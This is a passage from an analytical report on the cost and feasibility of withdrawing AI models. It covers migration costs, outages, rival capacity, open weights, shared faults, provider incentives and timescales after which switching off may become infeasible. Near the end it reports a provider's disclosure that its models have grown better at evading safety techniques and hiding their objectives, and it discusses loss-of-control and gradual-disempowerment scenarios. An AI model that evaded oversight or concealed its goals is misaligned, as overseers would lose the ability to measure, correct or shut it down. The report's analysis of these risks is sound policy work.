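| Indonesia, Grok, January 2026 | Users in Indonesia | None | 22 days | Conditional return after written commitments |
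| Malaysia, Grok, January 2026 | Users in Malaysia | None | 12 days | Return after new safeguards |
| United States, Fable 5, June 2026 | All users worldwide | None | About 19 days | Return with a new classifier |
| United States, Mythos 5, June 2026 | All approved organisations | None | 2 weeks for the first to return, longer for others | Gradual return, starting with a government-approved list |

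## Losing one model or losing the capability from every provider

When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, most of the developers who had tried it carried on with the company's previous model. If every model that can write code had stopped at once, they would have had only their own skills and older software. Losing one model mostly raises M, the migration term in the withdrawal formula, but losing the capability from every provider can raise all the other terms too.

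The insurer in the earlier example let its claims staff shrink from 100 to 61 after adopting AI. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims a day and each person can process ten by hand, so 390 a day go unprocessed without AI. If the insurer needs ten working days to get a rival's model running, the backlog reaches 3,900 claims. If no provider offers a suitable model, the insurer has to hire, and every other insurer would be looking for the same recruits. At five recruits a month, the backlog grows for eight months and reaches about 36,000 claims, more than nine times the backlog from switching models.

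### How many customers use several models

Many companies have tried a second model, but few seem to rely on one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that among firms using AI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share using more than one in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these multi-model firms put over 90% of their usage into a single model, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the firms were experimenting with the others.

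The figures count models, not providers. OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm with two models often had two from OpenAI. The second model helps if OpenAI withdraws the first, but not if a government bars OpenAI. But some Azure customers may also have had accounts with other providers, which the data would not include.

### Where users go when models and prices change

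Demirer and colleagues also studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Its users change models quickly. The ten leading models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point that year.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and a bank or hospital would probably move more slowly. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models (Nagle and Yue, 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*).

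Users often stay with the same company when they change models. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. These users chose to upgrade, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to how people would respond if a model were withdrawn, but it suggests that many would first try another model from the same provider.

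Developers' responses to prices also suggest that they treat hosts as interchangeable and models as different products. When several companies host the same open-weight model, a host that cuts its price by 1% gains about 1.1% more usage, by Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate. Part of that gain comes from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts. Across different models, *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage, though this understates the effect of price because better models tend to cost more.

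### Open-weight models as a fallback

In late 2026, the best models with downloadable weights were some months behind the best closed ones, a gap that matters little for much everyday work. In December 2025, about 90% of usage on OpenRouter went to models that scored roughly 0.6 or less on a combined benchmark index, although the best model scored above 0.7. Programmers used the strongest models, with an average score of 0.51, and translators the weakest, at 0.32. A translation firm could therefore replace a closed model with a downloadable one more easily than a software company could.

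Benchmark scores probably make switching to an open model look easier than it is. Open models cost almost 90% less than closed ones with the same score, yet their share of OpenRouter usage peaked at 45% in August 2025 and had fallen to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks don't measure some important abilities, or that customers worry about privacy, reputation and support. Whatever the reason, many customers pay far more for closed models, so they would expect to lose something by falling back on open ones.

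### Whether rivals could take everyone

A rival's model is a fallback only if the rival has enough computing capacity to serve the additional users. Providers already run short at times. In *AIDA*, a registry of AI outages (Wu, 2026), capacity overload caused 19% of the disruptions for which AI companies gave a cause.

Suppose the leading provider handles 40 of every 100 requests and its rivals handle the other 60. If the rivals normally use 80% of their computing capacity, they could handle 75 requests in total, 15 more than usual. If the leading provider's 40 requests had to move to the rivals, the rivals could take 15 of them, or about 38%. The table shows the results for other cases.

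| Share of the provider that stops | Absorbed if rivals run at 60% of capacity | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | All | 75% | 33% |
| 40% | All | 38% | 17% |
| 50% | 67% | 25% | 11% |

The shares cover the range that the largest company held on OpenRouter in 2025. The capacity rates are assumptions, and the calculation assumes that every request needs the same amount of computing. The bottom row is probably the closest to consumer chat. In Sensor Tower's May 2026 estimates, ChatGPT had about 55% of the combined monthly users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, counting people once for each app they use.

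Rivals could stretch their capacity by limiting heavy users or postponing jobs that can wait until night. They could also offer newcomers a smaller model. If it needed half as much computing power per request, the rivals in the 40% example could handle 75% of the displaced requests instead of 38%.

The provider that stopped would also still have its computers. If it withdraws only one model version, it can run an older one on the same machines, so there may be no shortage. If a government bars the whole company, rivals might rent its machines, but they would first have to sign contracts and install their own models. In the meantime, many users would face slow service or a waiting list even though a good substitute existed.

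### What short outages show

Outages are brief, unplanned withdrawals, and they are common. Wu counted 709 disruptions of between one hour and 24 hours at 17 AI companies from January 2025 to October 2026, looking only at services that matter to developers. Anthropic had 303, averaging 2.8 hours, and OpenAI had 175, averaging 5.1 hours. During many of the disruptions, errors were frequent but some requests still worked.

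Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on it. During eight major outages between February and August 2023, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average, according to Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. The fall was greater for companies that had just published news, which would fit with investors using ChatGPT to digest it. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He found that trading volume among small private investors fell 5.6% during ChatGPT outages.

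A 6% fall in trading doesn't mean investors lost 6%, because some may have traded a few hours later and others may have been better off not trading. ChatGPT also had few competitors in early 2023. Cheng told Lee that large financial institutions now use several AI tools, so the failure of one should not shut down the market.

Wu's own study covers more recent outages. It follows people who write programs that trade automatically on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new programs and their trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts that released a new trading program fell by about a third (confidence interval 8% to 51%). Over that day and the next three, the total drop was smaller, at 15%, perhaps because developers released some delayed programs later. Programs already in use kept trading at their normal rate.

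The same accounts released other kinds of program about as often as usual, which makes it more likely that the outages caused the fall. But these are unusual developers in a very competitive market, and the blockchain doesn't show who used AI or who switched to a rival. The result suggests that d stays above zero in the first hours even when a rival exists. When people expect a service to return the same day, many will wait instead of setting up another one. A permanent withdrawal would give them a stronger reason to switch.

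People can also keep some of what they learned from AI. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When it went down for a few hours, they kept working at their faster pace, and their work without it was nearly as good. But such a short outage can't show how they would manage after months without the assistant.

### The three outages of 3 September 2026

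On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down together. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported that users in the United States filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone.

The companies gave different explanations, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI said a routing error had kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific Time, and it later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that ended by 9:16 a.m. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and some of its services were disrupted for about three and a half hours.

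SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the failure in Memphis affected other companies that used its computers. Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether the overlap was a coincidence or came from a hidden shared dependency.

By Wu's totals, Anthropic's services had disruptions about 5.2% of the time and OpenAI's about 5.5%. If these disruptions were unrelated, they would be expected to overlap for roughly 47 hours over the 22 months. For all three companies, the expected overlap is less than two hours, even if Grok's developer was responsible for every disruption at the six other non-Chinese companies in the registry. A short outage at all three in almost two years could therefore be chance, especially if failures cluster in busy working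 hours.

Shared infrastructure is still a weakness. Among the disruptions with a stated cause, 27% began at a cloud company that the AI provider depended on. Companies left the cause out of 95% of their status reports, so the true share is uncertain. A customer who wants protection against such failures needs a standby model in a different data centre, and can't tell from the provider's name alone where a model runs.

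### Weights that people have already downloaded

Customers who run an open-weights model on their own computers can keep using it during an outage at the company that made it. This makes open weights a good fallback for users, but it also makes a capability much harder to withdraw.

In December 2025, 90 companies were hosting models on OpenRouter, up from 27 about a year earlier, and at least ten of them offered each of the 14 most widely hosted open models. A government could order an open model's developer to delete the weights and tell hosts within its borders to stop offering the model. But any company with enough suitable chips, including one in another country, can run a copy. People can also modify the model and release it under a new name. To withdraw it fully, the government would have to find every copy on every private computer, which is close to impossible.

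It could still withdraw several things that users value:

- **Hosting.** Large models need expensive computers, so most people rent access. If the main hosts dropped a model, casual users would lose it and everyone else would pay more.
- **Updates.** Without new versions, a downloaded model falls behind its competitors and knows nothing about recent events.
- **The strongest models.** Only ten companies offered closed models on OpenRouter at the end of 2025. Each can switch off its own, provided that nobody has stolen the weights.

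A ban on the closed models would therefore set the capability back by some months, to the level of the best downloaded model. For most users, this limits the daily loss g, as long as hosting remains legal and there are enough computers. It also limits what the ban can achieve, because attackers can use the same open models.

A hosting ban would also make law-abiding users bear most of W. A hospital would obey the ban and go back to having people do the work, while a criminal with one copy of a model and a few rented computers could carry on. The ban would still make large-scale misuse more expensive.

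### A fault in every leading model

When only one model is faulty, customers can easily switch to a rival, so a regulator can justify withdrawing it on fairly weak evidence of danger. That changes if the rival's model has the same fault, because the replacement is then no safer.

Models from different companies can share faults because their developers use similar methods and data. Hopkins and colleagues point out that developers also train AI systems on the outputs of other AI systems, which makes it hard to trace where an error began. They argue that AI supply chains lack the redundancy that helps other industries isolate a faulty part. A mistake in one widely copied model could reach many others before anyone noticed.

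A shared source of faults can greatly raise the chance that every model develops one in the same year. Suppose each of three leading models has a 5% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three have one in the same year is 1 in 8,000. If half of each model's risk comes from a source that affects all three together, the chance is about 1 in 40. These probabilities are invented, but they show why counting suppliers can make a system seem safer than it is.

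Financial markets face a related problem. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models what happens as more investors use AI to interpret news. In the model, prices become more accurate at first, but beyond a certain point they become less accurate because investors who rely on language models make the same mistakes at the same time. Cheng made a similar point to Lee, that investors can be misled whether they use Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. Using several suppliers protects an investor against an outage but does much less against an error that all their models make.

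Organisations could sometimes keep using AI despite a shared fault. If the fault came from a recent training method, customers could return to models trained before that method was introduced, as long as providers still had them. If it affected only one kind of task, providers could block that task and leave the rest running. But if no model were safe for the work, organisations would have to use people or older software, which would be the most expensive response.

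Customers can partly check in advance whether a standby model could replace their main one. When they find a serious error in the main model, they can give the same input to the standby. A standby that makes the same error is useful in an outage but not as a replacement for a faulty model.

### Why a provider may not want to go first

When users can easily switch to another provider, a shutdown disrupts them little but can cost their original provider a lot, because some of them may not come back. Suppose a provider earns $1 billion a month and shuts down its service for two weeks to repair a fault. It loses about $470 million in sales during the shutdown. If a tenth of its customers never return, it loses another $100 million every month, and within five months those losses exceed the sales lost during the shutdown.

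Customers who leave have a reason not to return, because they would have to pay for a second migration. Market leaders can also lose their position quickly. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter usage peaked at about half in early 2025, but Google overtook Anthropic later that year.

A provider can reduce this risk by keeping an older model ready, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable, so that customers have a substitute without leaving the company. A shortage of computers at rival companies would also protect the provider, since those rivals couldn't serve its customers. Neither helps much if all the provider's models are faulty and several competitors have spare capacity.

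Providers have the least incentive to withdraw a faulty model when their rivals' models have the same fault. The first provider to stop would lose customers to those rivals, and the public would be hardly any safer. Each provider could reasonably wait for the others to stop first. A government could remove the disadvantage of going first by ordering all of them to stop together, but users would then have no other provider to switch to.

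## How long until switching off becomes infeasible

A withdrawal is economically infeasible when it costs more than the harm people expect it to prevent, and politically infeasible when those who could order it would lose too much by doing so. For example, a provider that fears losing its customers may leave a faulty model running even when a shutdown would cost the public less than the fault.

### How the two thresholds come apart

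In August 2025, OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o within days, although every user had a newer model. The economic loss was probably small, but the users who bore it complained loudly, and many were paying customers. In June 2026, Commerce Department officials had Claude Fable 5 switched off worldwide over a fault that Anthropic considered minor. The officials lost almost nothing from the shutdown, so they could easily order it whether or not it was worthwhile.

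*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists reasons people may leave an AI system on even when they see that it should go offline. Their organisation may earn money with it, or essential services may run on it. Powerful investors may resist, and managers who staked their reputations on the system may be slow to admit a problem. W, the cost of withdrawal to users, includes interrupted services and customers' lost income. It excludes investors' losses and damage to managers' reputations, though these can still prevent a withdrawal.

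Crossing either threshold is reversible. Stronger evidence of danger can justify a disruptive withdrawal, and customers can make withdrawal less disruptive by building fallbacks.

### One insurer after a month, a year and three years

The insurer from the earlier examples receives 1,000 claims a day, enough for 100 handlers working by hand, and has lost 15% of its staff each year since it adopted AI. Suppose the AI stops without notice, on these assumptions:

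- Each claim that the remaining staff can't process costs $100 in outside help or compensation.
- If a rival's model is available, the insurer gets it running in 2 working days after a month of AI use, 5 after a year and 10 after three years.
- Migration costs $5,000 after a month, $25,000 after a year and $52,000 after three years. Going back to older claims software costs the same.
- If no model is available, the insurer hires five handlers a month and spends $15,000 to recruit and train each one.

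| Time in use | Handlers left | Rival model | g × d | M | K | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 99 | Yes | $2,000 | $5,000 | 0 | $7,000 |
| One year | 85 | Yes | $75,000 | $25,000 | 0 | $100,000 |
| Three years | 61 | Yes | $390,000 | $52,000 | 0 | $442,000 |
| One month | 99 | No | $21,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $41,000 |
| One year | 85 | No | $630,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 | $880,000 |
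| Three years | 61 | No | $3.61 million | $52,000 | $585,000 | $4.25 million |

After three years, the shortfall is 390 claims a day, so g starts at $39,000 a day. If the insurer can switch to a rival's model, it pays that for ten days. If it can't, it pays for about eight months, though g shrinks as recruits arrive. If the AI never returns, the insurer also pays the 39 new handlers $80,000 each, or $3.1 million a year in total.

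The insurer's spending on AI is a poor measure of these losses. Companies pay less than $75 a month on average for each Claude Enterprise user who doesn't write code (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). At that price, AI access for 61 handlers would cost less than $55,000 a year.

### The assumption that matters most

Without a rival, the three-year cost is almost ten times as high. The next table shows how much the $4.25 million figure changes when one of the other assumptions is varied.

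| Assumption | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of migration | $4.2 million | $4.3 million |
| Cost to recruit and train a handler | $4.0 million | $4.8 million |
| Recruits per month | $7.4 million | $2.7 million |
| Cost of an unprocessed claim | $2.4 million | $7.9 million |
| Share of staff who leave each year | $1.5 million | $10.9 million |

Staff losses matter most because, with more vacancies, the insurer falls further behind each day and takes longer to fill them. If it had replaced everyone who left and kept its staff in practice, W would be about $52,000, with or without a rival. Its hiring policy therefore affects the cost more than anything about the model does.

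To find the economic threshold, suppose the provider has 10,000 customers like this one, and its model has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage unless someone switches it off. The expected harm is $2 billion, so withdrawing the model is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. With a rival available, withdrawal would cost the customers $1 billion in total after one year and $4.4 billion after three, so it stops being worthwhile somewhere in between. Without a rival, it would cost $410 million after a month but $8.8 billion after a year, and probably more, because 10,000 insurers would compete for the same recruits.

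If investigators then found that the chance of disaster was 10%, the expected harm would rise to $10 billion, and withdrawal after a year would be worthwhile again even without a rival. The threshold therefore depends on how well people understand the fault as well as on how long they have used the model.

### What the actual withdrawals show

| Withdrawal | Time in use | Notice to users | Time to complete | Outcome |
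|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | 16 hours | None | At once | Microsoft had no dependent customers to consider |
| Fable 5, 2026 | 3 days | None | Hours | Most users went back to the previous model |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Weeks | None | At once, for new downloads | Existing users kept the app |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 4 months | None | Within a day | OpenAI restored it after four weeks |
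| GPT-4o, August 2025 | 15 months | None | Within a day | OpenAI gave it back to paying users |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | About 15 months | 6 months | 6.5 to 7.5 months | Other models took over the work |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 21 months | 15 days | On the planned date | Protesters failed to bring it back to ChatGPT |

Time in use is a poor predictor of how long a withdrawal takes. GPT-4o and the Pentagon's Claude had each been in use for about 15 months, but OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in a day, while the Pentagon took more than half a year to remove Claude. OpenAI only had to change its own app, but the Pentagon had to rebuild workflows and approve replacements first. None of these products had been in use for two years, so none provides a real case to compare with the three-year rows in the insurer example.

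The cases are also a biased sample, because most began when somebody judged that a withdrawal would be bearable. A regulator who decides that a withdrawal would be too disruptive issues no order, and a provider that keeps a faulty model running makes no announcement. The withdrawals that people considered and rejected would probably have been more disruptive on average than those in the table. Easy withdrawals can also go unrecorded, as when an office ends a pilot, but they are little help in locating the thresholds.

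The waivers for civilian agencies and the Pentagon's exemptions for Claude come closest to a record of the missing cases. If such waivers became more common and agencies kept renewing them every year, that would be evidence that the agencies felt unable to stop using those systems.

### What a provider stands to lose

Anthropic disclosed its finances before it went public in 2026, so outsiders can estimate how a shutdown would affect it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of that year came from business customers who pay by usage. Many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not anyone uses it.

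Anthropic had $895.4 billion in spending commitments and expected another $150–175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). These figures overstate the immediate pressure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports that the commitments run until 2045, with $69.8 billion due in the year after September 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate.

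Anthropic's sales were about $184 million a day in the third quarter, and it owes an average of $191 million a day over the following year. If it shut down every model for two weeks, it would lose about $2.6 billion in sales while $2.7 billion in payments fell due. It could afford this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, enough to cover nearly two years of payments at that rate with no sales. A permanent loss of customers would be much harder to withstand, because Anthropic needs rapid growth to meet its later commitments.

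Withdrawing one version would cost Anthropic far less, since most customers could use another of its models. Longer contracts also make it safer for a provider to withdraw a faulty version. Kahn reports that Anthropic is moving large customers to multi-year deals that they can't cancel and that set a minimum spend. By June 2026, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, or about two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But a customer with such a contract may have to pay both companies if it switches to a rival.

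Shareholders have limited power to punish Anthropic's leaders for a costly shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. The law also requires directors to balance profit against the public benefit. These rules allow the leaders to withdraw a product but don't make it likely that they will. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic won't slow the development of the most advanced models unless the whole industry does, and it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

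### Markets, jobs and lobbying

A government also has to consider people who hold AI shares through a pension or an index fund. If companies tied to AI make up a third of a share index and a shutdown cuts their value by a tenth, the index falls by about 3%. Savers could bear such a loss, but a finance minister would hear about it the same day, while the harm the shutdown prevented might never become visible. Share prices may also react little to a narrow order, as in Italy during the ChatGPT ban.

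The effect on jobs could be an argument for or against a shutdown. AI companies and data centre builders would have less work, but an employer like the insurer would have to hire. Few firms have cut staff because of AI so far, so a minister who switched it off today would get little credit for saving jobs. Once many people have lost work to AI, unions might support a withdrawal that employers oppose.

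Companies lobbied both for and against the Fable shutdown. Cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors in AI should have expected the government to intervene, and predicted that it would intervene again within weeks. If investors come to treat interruptions as normal, each one will hurt share prices less, and officials will have less reason to fear ordering one.

### The argument that dependence outruns the discovery of faults

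Several researchers fear that by the time people find a serious fault in AI, they will depend on it too heavily to act. The argument starts with how fast AI spreads. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) points out that earlier dangerous technologies spread more slowly because they needed factories, specialists and supply chains. A company can copy a better AI model almost instantly and connect it to existing work. Adoption figures since 2022 support this premise well.

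The argument also assumes that organisations keep handing over more work. Shu and Wei describe how tasks flow to whichever system is most useful, with usefulness U defined as:

U = q/c + ηm

Here q is quality, c is cost, m is how well the system fits with everything built around it, and η is the weight of that fit. Each task an organisation gives the system increases m, which leads it to give the system more. If an established model has a q/c of 10 and a fit worth 3, a newcomer with no fit must reach a q/c of 13 before anyone has a reason to switch. The economist Brian Arthur described the same effect for technologies in general. According to Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, he showed how an inferior product can stay ahead because so many people already use it.

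Hila adds that delegation can be sensible for each person but bad for everyone. In this model, people who save effort by not checking AI output gradually lower the standard of what everyone relies on, and nobody gains by being the only one to check. Experienced staff could disappear from a whole industry in a similar way. These are theoretical results, and in 2026 most workers still did most of their tasks without AI.

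Switching off becomes infeasible only if people also discover faults more slowly than they become dependent. Amazon found the Fable jailbreak within two days of the model's release, whereas the first seven lawsuits over GPT-4o came 18 months after its release. Finding faults may get harder. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Claude also does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research, so if the company withdrew Claude to repair a fault, it might have to work without its most productive tool.

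The last premise is that people lose the power to insist on a shutdown. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies have to pay attention to people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does more of the work, they need people less. Economic power then shapes culture and politics, which in turn protect the economic arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose influence over society even if AI never suddenly seizes power.

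Such a loss would be harder to deal with than a faulty product, because every AI system involved might work exactly as its owner intended, so a regulator would have no particular model to withdraw. To reverse the process, governments would have to take a whole capability away from organisations that profit from it, after the people who want this have lost much of their leverage. This is a forecast, and the small effects of AI on employment so far suggest that any such process is at an early stage.

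### The reply that withdrawal stays affordable

Providers now retire most models within two years, so customers get regular practice at switching. Substitutes are also getting cheaper, which lowers the cost of testing and maintaining a standby. Rijo reports that Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers 40% less per task than Opus 5. If both trends continue, g and M for a single model may stay low however popular it becomes.

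PitchBook, a research firm for investors, estimates in *Anthropic* (2026) that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months but that switching costs last. It argues that companies have built Claude Code so deeply into their testing and compliance systems that a better model alone won't displace it. Programmers have changed tools quickly in the past, which counts against this view, but a large company's compliance system is harder to change than one programmer's editor.

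Frequent model retirements also give people no practice in working without AI, because one model replaces another. Outages might give them that practice. In Park and colleagues' simulations, periodic AI failures left people with 2.7 times as much skill, because they had to do the work themselves for a while. Nobody has tested this on real staff, and staff who just wait for the service to return would get no practice.

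Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise, so fear of AI could bring on a political conflict long before AI had taken over much of the work. This is a good objection to the idea that dependence will grow smoothly. But the GPT-4o protests show that people can also organise to keep a model running, and Jedlička himself counts attachment and lock-in among the forces at work.

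Other critics doubt that the case for a permanent loss of control is complete. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the claim that malfunctioning AI agents would be hard to shut down needs substantial further assumptions and evidence before it supports fears of an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that AI's capabilities may grow faster than people's ability to control them, but point out that existing safeguards may still have enough margin. They add that delegation is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can still make the decisions and replace the system.

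The reply is convincing for single models but much weaker for a capability that every provider offers. Cheaper and better models can make losing any one model less disruptive, but they also give organisations more reason to let staff go, which can make losing all of the models more disruptive.

### Timescales by kind of use

These estimates assume the fault is serious but not catastrophic. If people had strong evidence that a model might kill millions, almost any of these withdrawals would be worth the disruption.

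| What people would lose | When an immediate switch-off becomes infeasible | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One version of a general assistant or coding tool | Not while a good substitute has enough computing capacity | High |
| A product tuned to one version | One to two years after launch, or much later if users get several months' notice | Moderate |
| A companion persona | Politically, within months if many users are attached to it, but easier again once most have moved on | Low |
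| The only model approved for a classified or regulated system | About a year | Moderate |
| AI that has replaced most of a trained team | Two to five years after the employer stops replacing staff | Low |
| AI coding from every provider | Perhaps already, for companies that build mainly with agents | Low |
| A capability in downloadable weights | Within days of release, if many people download them | High |

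The estimate for companion personas is based mainly on GPT-4o, which OpenAI tried and failed to remove 15 months after its release, then removed at 21 months. The estimate for approved systems is based on the Pentagon's experience. It coped with six months' notice but would have had no approved substitute in an immediate shutdown.

For teams that AI has replaced, the range depends on how quickly people leave and forget their skills. At the forgetting rates that Park and colleagues fitted, someone who delegated everything would lose half their skill at spotting growths in a colonoscopy in about eight months, but a pilot who did the same would take almost 30 years to lose half their situational awareness. The evidence for these rates is thin, so the true range could be narrower or wider. The time also depends on what the employer does. One that keeps hiring and has staff regularly work without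 AI may never reach the point where switching off is infeasible, while one that closes a department on the day the AI arrives could reach it within months.
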